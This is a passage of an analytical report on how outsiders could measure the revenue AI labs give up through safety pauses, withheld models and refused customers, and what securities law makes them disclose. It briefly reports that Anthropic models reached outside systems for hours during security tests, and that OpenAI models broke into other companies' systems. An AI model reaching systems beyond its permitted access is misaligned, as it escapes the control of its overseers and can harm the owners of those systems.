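State attorneys general may also be entitled to some of this information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the attorneys general secured commitments from the company about decisions such as how quickly to resume training. If the group is right, the attorneys general could ask for the records behind the restart on 1 October. They would presumably ask whether OpenAI restarted too early, so their findings might help the public judge the company's caution more than its losses.

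To say something useful about the cost of a pause, evaluators would need to publish the start date the lab had planned before it decided to pause, what the chips were used for instead, how much later the lab then expected to release its next model, and its sales forecasts from before and after the decision. The forecasts could be wrong, and a lab might be tempted to inflate the earlier one, so evaluators should prefer an earlier forecast written before anyone was discussing a pause.

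The lab could reasonably object that release dates and sales forecasts are valuable to competitors, and that after giving up part of its lead, it doesn't want to give up more by publishing its plans. Evaluators could publish approximate findings instead, for example that the release had slipped by four to eight weeks and that the chips had mostly gone to customers. This would distinguish a pause that cost billions from one that cost almost nothing, without telling rivals much they couldn't guess.

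## Withheld products and refused customers

A lab that refuses to sell something usually leaves more evidence than one that stops training, and outsiders can often check that evidence without an evaluator's help. If the product was already on sale, its past revenue gives a rough idea of what the lab lost. If the lab turned a customer away, the customer can disclose the refusal.

From least to most visible, these measures are holding back a finished model, limiting who can use it, refusing a class of customers, withdrawing a product on sale and closing the company. Anthropic has chosen to do the first three. It has also withdrawn two models from sale, but only because a government ordered it to.

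### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude went on sale in March 2023. Anthropic said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI, and that the gap between Claude and the best public models had since narrowed.

CSET interprets this as a signal of restraint, because Anthropic accepted a loss of future revenue to encourage caution across the industry. But few outsiders knew about the model while Anthropic was holding it back, so the decision could hardly persuade anyone during that time. OpenAI, a rival, did eventually notice. The *New York Times* reported that Altman complained to Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member and a co-author of CSET's brief, that the brief criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

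Nobody can reliably estimate how much Anthropic lost by not releasing Claude earlier. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, so an earlier release might have been worth billions. But Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, and in mid-2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would be. If Anthropic expected few customers, it didn't realise how much it was giving up, and the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than a sacrifice it knew to be large.

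Sometimes a lab holds back a model it has no plans to sell. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to write convincing fake text. It released that version in November. OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2, so the wait cost it almost nothing in sales, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

Anthropic's latest hold on general releases could cost far more, because the company now has a large business to sell new models through. Amodei disclosed the hold on 30 November 2026, in the same essay that announced the training delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the hold is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) mentions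 better testing and protection against misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the hold among the company's voluntary steps, along with embedded evaluators, who could presumably confirm that a finished model exists.

To estimate the cost, outsiders would need to know which models were ready and when they would otherwise have gone on sale. Anthropic had released two models on 9 November, so if their successors weren't finished, the hold may have cost almost nothing by the end of the month. If a stronger model was ready, the hold could be very expensive. For the invented lab whose next model would add $1 billion a month in sales, a release hold would cost about $230 million a week, starting immediately.

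### Limiting who can use a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to invited organisations, for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) describes the model as the first that Anthropic publicly judged too risky for general release. Outsiders had better evidence than in 2022, because they knew the model existed and partners such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase could test whether it was as capable as Anthropic claimed.

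Anthropic promised Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free use, valued at its own prices. In the first half of 2026 the company spent about 15 cents on computing for each dollar of sales, so the full amount would cost it about $15 million. Once they had used that up, members would pay five times the price of Claude Opus, which was then Anthropic's best model on general sale. Limited access therefore brought in some revenue.

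*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies might have similar models within six to twelve months. If so, it was giving up sales when it could have charged the most, so even a short restriction could have been expensive.

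A shortage of chips might also explain the restriction. A draft announcement that *Fortune* found before the launch described the model as expensive to run, and a company short of chips might well sell such a model to a few customers at a high price. But a shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic limited the model to defensive work, and Anthropic's partners could check that the model really found serious security flaws. So outsiders had good evidence that the model was dangerous but could not easily tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up for that reason.

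Officials reacted without knowing the cost. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute.

### Refusing customers

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. It already refused to sell in China itself, so the new rule mainly affected Chinese companies' businesses abroad. Anthropic said it did this because a government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and because the companies might use Claude for military purposes or to develop competing models.

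The *Financial Times* reported an Anthropic executive's estimate that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei put the loss at several hundred million, which seems higher. Both figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders have no accounts to check them against.

Amodei wrote in an October 2025 statement that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A loss of $200 million to $300 million a year would be 3% to 4% of the $7 billion. At that rate of growth, the company would replace the lost revenue in about two weeks.

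Refused customers provided some confirmation. Users of ByteDance's coding tool Trae could see that it stopped offering Claude that November, but not how much ByteDance had been paying. The rule also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because it made it harder for competitors to copy Claude by training on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some companies evidently got around its restrictions, which would reduce the lost revenue.

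The dispute with the Department of War was much more public. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Before Anthropic refused the department's terms, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had set a deadline and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic therefore knew refusing could cost it far more than the contract, which makes the refusal better evidence of sincerity than if the cost had come as a surprise.

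Outsiders could see the losses begin. The State Department switched to an OpenAI model, and defence contractors, starting with Lockheed Martin, began replacing Claude. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Department of War on the evening of the deadline, so outsiders could also see which competitor benefited.

The total is much less certain. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Another executive said a partner's move to a rival had eliminated more than $100 million in expected sales. Companies asking a court for protection have good reason to emphasise the harm. The prospectus was vaguer, warning that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Even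 a loss of one or two billion dollars would be hard to detect in Anthropic's fast-growing revenue.

The lawsuit gave outsiders evidence that they wouldn't get from a training pause. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company. The ruling independently supported Anthropic's claim that it was losing business because of its refusal. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, so the final cost depends partly on what the judges decide.

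Companies sometimes turn customers away without sacrificing anything for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. Anyone who tried to join could see the refusal, and every 10,000 people turned away for a month would have paid $2 million. Siddiqui reports that existing subscribers kept their access and that cheaper plans stayed open, so some of the people turned away probably bought a cheaper plan instead.

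OpenAI was open about the reason for the freeze. If it had called the freeze a precaution against misuse of Astra, most of the people it turned away couldn't have known that this wasn't the real reason. The story would have been plausible because OpenAI was also discussing a slowdown for safety at the time, and Siddiqui's article covers the freeze and the slowdown together under the label "double-pause".

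### Withdrawing a product on sale

In early June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general sale and Mythos 5 for approved customers. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, and they stayed off for 19 days. Within days, Fortune (2026) discussed the shutdown as a risk for prospective shareholders.

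Outsiders could time this stoppage almost to the day, whereas they learned of the end of OpenAI's September training halt three weeks late. They still couldn't tell what the stoppage cost Anthropic. The models had been on sale for only three days, so there was little past revenue to compare with, and many customers presumably went back to older Claude models. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter anyway. Because the company was obeying an order, outsiders also couldn't learn from the shutdown what it would give up voluntarily.

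On 5 February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would voluntarily stop selling tobacco in its 7,600 stores, because selling it was inconsistent with the company's purpose of helping people stay healthy. CVS published an estimate that it would lose about $2 billion of sales and roughly 17 cents of profit per share each year. The estimate included lost sales of other products that smokers bought, and CVS could make it because it had years of sales records.

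The later results roughly fit the estimate. CVS's departments outside the pharmacy counter had been selling about $20 billion a year, so losing $2 billion would cut their sales by about 10% if nothing else changed. CVS stopped selling tobacco in early September 2014, about a month ahead of schedule. In the second quarter of 2015, those departments' sales in established stores were almost 8% lower than a year earlier.

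The company's total revenue rose by more than 7% in the same quarter because its business managing prescription benefits for employers and insurers grew. Anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the sacrifice. AI labs rarely publish revenue for each model, so outsiders usually have only the total.

CVS's shares fell by about 1% on the day of the announcement. By the end of 2014 they were about 47% above that day's closing price, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by about 18%. CVS's other businesses were doing well, so giving up tobacco may not have raised the share price, but the case shows that a company can make a visible sacrifice of $2 billion a year without its shareholders ending up worse off.

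### Whether Anthropic has "given up revenue"

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue at many points, and he linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei's list of costly choices mixes lost sales with other kinds of cost.

| Amodei's example | What Anthropic gave up | A commercial reason to do it anyway |
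| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong biological safeguards | Computing for the filters, and sales to users whose harmless requests they block | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Delaying Mythos | Early sales of a model that rivals couldn't yet match | A shortage of chips |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own estimate | Making Claude harder to copy |
| The Department of War dispute | Federal sales, and some wary customers | Publicity and support from staff |
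| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law, and export controls on chips | Political goodwill | Rules that also restrict competitors |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Part of shareholders' stake | Public approval |

Only the first four involve lost sales or higher costs of serving customers, and the published amounts are small for a company of Anthropic's size. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the biological filters made up nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. If that share applied to all models, the filters would have cost about $120 million in the first half of the year.

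The gift of stock may be the largest item. If it amounts to 5% of the whole company, it would have been worth nearly $50 billion at the valuation Fortune gave in June. But it isn't revenue, and giving away shares doesn't slow the development of dangerous models.

Calvin had listed nine things he thought pointed the other way. They included $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that some of these were ordinary business and that the policy needed flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

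Calvin's list makes the claim that Anthropic has given up revenue less reassuring, but doesn't contradict it, because a company can turn away some customers while racing to build better models for the rest. Amodei chose his own examples, so his list leaves out occasions when Anthropic chose profit over safety. An outsider would need to see those decisions too to know how often Anthropic makes sacrifices.

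Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. Amodei points out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every example. This is a fair point, since a critic could do the same for almost any business decision. The suggested motives also differ from case to case, and it would be something of a coincidence if a chip shortage, a fear of copying and a wish for publicity had each favoured the cautious choice.

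Anthropic knowingly gave up sales when it refused Chinese-controlled companies and the Department of War, and it probably did so with Mythos. Outsiders have much less evidence for Amodei's further claim that it gave up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. The best candidate is its decision to withhold the early Claude, but nobody knows how much that lost the company. Anthropic's prospectus emphasizes its sacrifices less than Amodei did, and Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

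### What a lab gains by refusing

When a lab refuses a customer, outsiders can see that loss more easily than any customers the lab gains as a result. The net cost of the refusal is the lost profit minus the value of any new customers, easier recruitment and better reputation it brings, so the net cost can be much smaller than the visible loss, or even negative.

The contract in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was worth up to $100 million a year, so about 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would have replaced the revenue. The day after the deadline, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. By 3 March Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. Most of that growth probably had nothing to do with the dispute, since it came largely from businesses and only a few days had passed since the deadline.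 But the contract was only about half a per cent of the new total, so even a small increase in sales because of the dispute could have replaced it.

CVS found a more direct way to benefit from giving up tobacco sales, one that could take customers from its competitors. Within weeks, its prescription-benefits business was offering employers plans that charged their staff up to $15 extra for using a pharmacy that still sold tobacco.

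Safety may have a similar commercial value for Anthropic. The website The State of AI argues that the company could discuss existential risk for five years at little cost to its business, because doing so set it apart from other labs. Fortune suggested in April that restricting Mythos could also "pay off in the long run". Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it attract staff. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, joined in 2026 because of that reputation. But by September he had left and was publicly accusing the major labs of racing recklessly, so a lab can't rely on its reputation to keep the people it attracts.

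The objection is stronger against warnings than against refusals. A lab can issue a warning without losing sales, but when it refuses a customer, it loses at least that one and can only hope that others will make up for it. An outsider judging sincerity should ask what the lab expected when it decided. Anthropic faced a threat that its finance chief later valued in billions, and it couldn't have counted on topping the app charts. If the refusal ended up costing it little, that was mostly luck and doesn't make the decision less sincere.

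The luck should affect how outsiders judge the next refusal. Every lab has now seen that a public fight over principles can attract customers, so an insincere lab has more reason to start one, preferably with a customer it can afford to lose. Refusing a small buyer with a bad reputation would now be weak evidence that a lab is sincere.

A company that refuses one customer can still sell the same product to everyone who admires the refusal. A lab that stopped improving its models would find it harder to profit from such goodwill, because its product would gradually fall behind.

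### Closing the company

Some people worried about AI argue that a leading lab should shut down and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Governments would find it hard to ignore a hugely valuable company that destroyed itself for that reason.

A lab that has shut down can't win customers or sell more of its old products, so none of the usual commercial gains could offset the loss. Everyone could also see the loss, because every customer would lose the service and the lab's shares would lose most of their value.

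Sceptics would mainly doubt the lab's reason. They might say that it was losing money and wanted a noble excuse to quit. That would be easy to believe of a struggling company, but much harder to believe of Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and raised another $81 billion in its share sale, according to the Associated Press. A determined sceptic could still suggest that Anthropic had found a way out of its $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations.

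Outsiders would also need to check what happened to the staff, the chips and the model weights. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If a lab shut down and its researchers carried on together at a competitor, the lab's shareholders would have made an enormous sacrifice, but AI development might hardly slow down.

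The most common objection to closing a lab is that its own safety research would be lost. To avoid this, the lab could stop selling and improving its models, and spend its remaining money on safety research and on persuading other labs and governments to slow down. Its revenue would fall to almost nothing, which any outsider could see in its next accounts. But its bills would continue. Anthropic's obligations for the twelve months after September 2026 are $70.7 billion. At that rate, the roughly $210 billion it has would last about three years, unless its suppliers released it from some of its contracts.

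## What public and private companies must disclose

A listed company must tell its shareholders if it closes down, but no US rule specifically requires a company to announce that it has stopped training an AI model or to estimate the sales it loses by stopping. What outsiders learn depends mostly on whether the lab's managers think the pause matters to investors, and on what they choose to publish.

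The rules also depend on who owns the lab. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. OpenAI has taken steps towards a listing but doesn't appear to have completed one. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that reports mainly on much larger businesses.

### What a listed lab must tell investors

US law doesn't require companies to announce all important news as it happens. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. A company has that duty if a specific rule requires disclosure, or if silence would make its earlier statements to investors misleading.

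Most of the specific rules cover only material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. To judge whether an event that might not happen is material, the court in *Basic* weighed the event's probability against the size of its effect.

| Rule | Would it reveal that training had stopped? | Would it reveal forgone revenue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus, including risk factors | Yes, if the pause is material when the company sells its shares | As a warning, usually without a figure |
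| Discussion of known trends | If the pause is likely to have a material effect on results | Perhaps the direction and a rough size |
| Quarterly and annual accounts | No | No |
| Form 8-K, for sudden events | Not unless the pause involves something on the form's list | No |
| Fair disclosure | Only if the company has told selected investors | Only if it has told them that too |
| Nasdaq's disclosure rule | If it is material, though the company can sometimes wait | Not as a separate figure |

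A lab has the strongest legal reason to mention a pause when it first sells shares to the public. Its prospectus must describe what makes the shares risky, and investors can sue the company over a material error or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

The rule on known trends comes closest to covering forgone revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, requires companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or profit. Under the SEC's guidance, managers first consider whether an event is likely to happen. If they can't rule it out, they assume it will happen and must discuss it unless a material effect isn't reasonably likely. A lab that has already postponed a training run is past the first step, so its managers only have to judge the size of the effect.

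Managers could reasonably disagree about whether to disclose such a loss, and a lawyer could defend either decision. The invented lab described earlier would have earned $67 billion in the year without a pause. Its delay cost it $1.5 billion of those sales, or 2.2%. If 5% of customers had also left, the loss within the year would have been $3.15 billion, or 4.7%. SEC staff accept 5% as a first rule of thumb for judging errors in accounts, but warn companies not to rely on it alone. Both losses are below that threshold, yet even the smaller one equals three-quarters of the lab's $2 billion quarterly profit.

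Anthropic's first regular report will be its annual report for 2026, due at the end of March 2027, because its prospectus already covered the third quarter of 2026. The training delay should be over by then. If the delayed model would have gone on sale in the spring, the first accounts to include any lost sales will be those for the second quarter, due in mid-August. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in 2025 that the agency would propose letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Six-monthly reports would spread the effect of a six-week delay across 26 weeks of sales rather than 13.

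#### Sudden events and selective disclosure

A listed company must file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, when something on a fixed list happens. The list includes major contracts, changes of chief executive and material cyberattacks, but not postponing research. A company may choose to report other news on the form.

If thieves stole a publicly listed lab's model weights, the lab would have to report the theft within four business days of deciding that it was material. A lab that stopped training to prevent a theft would have nothing to report under the same rule. Outsiders therefore get less evidence about the precaution than about the theft, even though the precaution is better evidence of the lab's intentions.

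ABC News and Nolan based their reports of Anthropic's 30 November delay on Amodei's essay, and neither mentions a Form 8-K. Anthropic may still have filed one voluntarily, since reporters often ignore such filings, but it wouldn't have had to state the delay's cost in the form.

Regulation FD, the SEC's fair disclosure rule, stops a company from giving material news to selected investors or analysts before everyone else, but it doesn't require the company to release the news at all. It also doesn't cover conversations with government officials, so a listed lab could tell the White House about a pause, as OpenAI did in August, without telling the public.

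The rule affects where a lab announces a pause. In 2012 the chief executive of Netflix posted viewing figures on his personal Facebook page. The SEC investigated and concluded that an executive's personal page is unlikely to count as public disclosure unless the company has told investors to look there. Amodei published his essay on his personal website, but the news spread quickly. Lotz reported it at 9:07 a.m. New York time, 23 minutes before Nasdaq's regular trading began.

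Nasdaq has a broader rule that listed companies must promptly publish material information that would be expected to affect the value of their shares. They can wait if they can keep the information confidential and early disclosure would harm their plans. The rule is the closest thing to a general duty to announce a pause, but companies make the first judgement about what is material, and courts have generally not let investors sue over breaches of exchange rules.

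A pause can also be material because investors like it. If news of a delay raises the share price by several per cent, investors evidently consider it important, even if the lab loses few sales. A lab might therefore have to disclose a pause that cost it almost nothing.

#### Penalties for a false claim

Going public probably changes the penalty for lying about a pause more than it changes what a lab must disclose. If Anthropic were public and announced a delay that never took place, people who bought shares after the announcement could sue for fraud if the price fell when the truth came out. The SEC could also bring a case, and in large cases it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects. An employee who knew that the training run had started on time would therefore have a financial reason to report it, as well as the moral reasons that commenters on LessWrong had in mind.

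Securities fraud law covers private companies too, but their shares change hands less often and fewer people could claim a loss.

The threat of an investor lawsuit is a strong deterrent to falsely stating that training has stopped, but it does little to deter a company from exaggerating what stopping cost. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and a court would probably treat that as an opinion. To win, an investor would have to show something like a secret forecast in which Anthropic expected to lose nothing.

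### Whether any rule requires an estimate of lost sales

The closest thing to a rule requiring companies to disclose the cost of a pause is an item on Form 8-K about closing or disposing of part of a business. A company that commits to such a plan must estimate the charges it expects to record in its accounts, such as redundancy pay and the cost of ending contracts, but not the sales it will no longer make.

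A company can publish an estimate of lost sales, as CVS did when it stopped selling tobacco, but it can't freely mix that estimate with its results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many companies wanted to show investors what they would have earned in a normal year. SEC staff indicated that they would object to adjusted earnings that added back lost revenue. The objection makes sense, because nobody can audit sales that didn't happen, and a company in trouble would be tempted to overstate them.

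A lab could still disclose its estimate of the pause's cost separately, with its assumptions. But it would need a reasonable basis for the figure, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to give one. A lab's silence about the cost is therefore not strong evidence that the cost was small.

### What Anthropic told investors about its delays

Anthropic first published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported the same day that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. Anthropic didn't say which model it was, when the delay occurred or whether the launch schedule had changed.

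The prospectus also revealed a smaller stoppage. During security tests before release, four Anthropic models had reached outside computer systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Radar Digital reports that the company then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and temporarily stopped using the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskiest.

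Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety and security measures only in general terms. It warned that security interruptions could delay revenue and weaken its competitive position. EconoTimes reports that it also warned that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, and that training a frontier model can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Investors can learn almost nothing from "many millions" when the company's computing bill was $9.9 billion in one quarter.

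#### One delay or two

It isn't clear whether the delay in the prospectus is the one Amodei announced five weeks later. Both delays involved pretraining a new model, lasted more than a month, and were meant to protect the weights. Amodei wrote that the company had decided on the delay "recently", which could mean October.

But Anthropic disclosed the first delay before the start of November, when the run in Amodei's essay was due to begin, and apparently described it as something that had already happened. It also gave theft as the only reason, whereas Amodei cited alignment too. These differences could come from a lawyer's short summary of a decision that the company was still working out. They could equally mean that Anthropic had delayed an earlier model, perhaps one that was on sale by the time of the announcement.

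Earlier drafts of the prospectus could help show which delay it describes. Anthropic submitted the first draft confidentially to the SEC on 1 June, almost five months before the public saw a version. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that uses this procedure must publish every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If the sentence about the delay is already in a summer draft, it describes an earlier delay, but if it first appears in October, it more likely describes the one Amodei announced.

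The same comparison would be useful for the later versions. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and Rijo reports that the company added its third-quarter results and text about AI safety.

Whether there was one delay or two affects how much credit the November announcement deserves. If there was one, investors could have read about it three weeks before they bought shares, and the essay mainly added the length, the dates and a second reason. If there were two, Anthropic has postponed pretraining more often than most people realise. It mentioned the first delay in only one sentence of a very long document, and an insincere lab would gain little from doing that.

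Few readers seem to have noticed the sentence. Mowshowitz went through the filing closely, and his ten main conclusions don't include the delay.

#### How far to trust risk factors

The sentence was easy to miss. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. At 250 words a minute, the 69,800 words on risks to investors would take more than four and a half hours to read. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus because the existing kind covers so little of the risk to people other than investors.

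Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves. If revenue growth slows, Anthropic can point out that it warned investors about the possible effect of safety measures. Including the warning costs nothing and omitting it could be expensive, so a company will include it even if it expects the effect to be tiny. A reader who treats the warning as an estimate of cost would probably overestimate what Anthropic is giving up.

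A company selling shares also has a reason to understate the cost, since buyers may not want to hear that managers will sacrifice profit. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did this. He reads the filing as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. An investor who believed that would expect any long delay in training to be costly, but still couldn't estimate the cost.

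These incentives conflict, and it's hard to know which is stronger. Research on other companies suggests that risk factors carry some information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclose more about them. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that changes in the wording of companies' reports predict later share returns, which suggests that investors are slow to notice the changes. Both findings suggest that comparing successive versions is more useful than reading a single warning.

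The statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining is much better evidence than the warnings around it, because it is a claim about the past that could be false. Companies have learned to disclose such facts. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although its managers knew about a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. After that, a lab that had already delayed a model would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned only that safety work "may" cause delays.

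Anthropic probably mentioned the delay because of the law. That makes the sentence stronger evidence that the delay happened, but weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted credit for it.

### Duties to the public benefit

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' profits, its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors can therefore defend a costly pause more easily than an ordinary company's directors could. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these duties may conflict with its financial performance and affect the value of its shares.

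Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so state law requires each to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. The statement must include factual information based on standards that the board chooses. A board could choose to report the length and cost of each pause, or it could choose standards that a pause doesn't affect.

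Stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $106.45 on 30 November, $2 million would buy about 18,800 shares, a stake that a small fund could easily afford.

A stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can also ask to inspect certain company records. Since 2025, Delaware law has limited these records mainly to formal documents, but they still include board minutes and the papers directors received before a decision. If Anthropic's board approved the delay after seeing a forecast of lost sales, the records might include that forecast. Such a request is probably the best legal route to an estimate of forgone revenue. But the court would need some evidence to justify it, and companies usually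 insist that stockholders keep the papers confidential.

Anthropic's ordinary stockholders have little power to demand more disclosure. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's S-1, a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can elect most of the directors. This may make it easier for Anthropic to pause against investors' wishes, but it also means investors can't easily elect directors who would disclose what a pause cost.

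### What outsiders learn about a private lab

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential draft S-1 and that going public might take a while. It was therefore preparing a prospectus when it halted training in August and September, but it did not have to publish anything about the halts in that prospectus.

If OpenAI goes ahead with a listing, it will also have to publish the earlier drafts it sent to the SEC. Outsiders could then compare what it said before and after its models broke into other companies' systems. They might learn that lawyers considered the halts material, but probably not what the halts cost.

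OpenAI's large investors almost certainly know more than the public. Investors in private American companies usually negotiate the right to see annual and quarterly accounts, and sometimes the budget, in return for keeping them secret. The budgets from before and after a halt would be close to ideal evidence of what the company expected to lose. Private companies that issue a lot of shares to their staff often must also give those staff financial statements and a description of the risks. None of this reaches the public unless somebody leaks it.

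Quite a lot of information about private companies still gets out. In *Anthropic's S-1*, the investor website Augment tried to reconstruct Anthropic's prospectus while the real one was still confidential. It relied on announced funding rounds, investor documents that had reached the press, and a SpaceX filing that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Augment acknowledges that none of the information was audited and that some sources conflicted.

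Suppliers' filings are more reliable but very uneven, because disclosure depends on whether a contract is material to the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a July filing by TeraWulf. CoreWeave, a much larger company than TeraWulf, announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but didn't mention it in any SEC filing. Cape Fear Advisors also combined information from four other companies' filings to identify about $35 billion of debt financing some of Anthropic's chips.

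Outsiders can also estimate OpenAI's losses from the accounts of Microsoft, which owns more than a quarter of the company and includes a share of its losses in its own results. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, which implied that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion. Anyone can repeat this calculation for a quarter that includes a training halt. But as with Anthropic's own accounts, the total combines so many other changes that outsiders could not detect the effect of an 11-day halt.

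A prospectus would have required OpenAI to describe its halts and take responsibility for the description, rather than post only what it chose. But judging by Anthropic's example, that description might have been one sentence long.

### A lab inside a larger company

A pause at Google DeepMind would be even harder to find in the accounts. Alphabet reports on three segments: Google Services (which includes search and YouTube), Google Cloud, and Other Bets, a group of smaller businesses. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models outside all three, in a line called "Alphabet-level activities" that also includes various corporate costs. If that line fell by $600 million, outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepMind had stopped a training run.

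Alphabet also splits the revenue from Gemini between segments. When a business pays to use Gemini through Google's cloud, the money counts towards Google Cloud. Consumer subscriptions count towards Google Services, as does any extra advertising revenue that Gemini brings to search. If a new Gemini model arrived six weeks late, the lost sales would be spread over at least two segments, whose revenue also rises and falls for many other reasons.

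Alphabet's size also makes it easier to decide that a pause isn't material. The $1.5 billion that the invented lab lost was 2.2% of its annual sales, but would have been only 0.4% of Alphabet's $350 billion of revenue in 2024, and Alphabet has grown since. The $600 million of training costs would have been about 1.2% of Alphabet's research spending.

Managers couldn't safely rely on those percentages alone. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on the day reporters noticed a factual mistake in an advert for Bard, its first AI chatbot, even though Bard had no sales to lose. Investors evidently give Alphabet's position in AI far more weight than it has in the company's accounts, so news of a long pause at DeepMind might well be material.

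DeepMind's British subsidiary publishes separate accounts, but they reveal little about the cost of a pause. Its income comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research, and British private companies have nine months after their financial year ends to file. A pause in December 2026 might not appear in the accounts until September 2027, and then only if Alphabet had paid the subsidiary less because of it.

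### State AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are meant to inform the public about AI safety, and they apply to large labs, both public and private. Neither law requires a lab to announce a training pause or report its cost.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that had promised in its framework to stop training under certain conditions would therefore have to give its reasons for dropping the promise, but it wouldn't have to report that it had stopped training to keep it.

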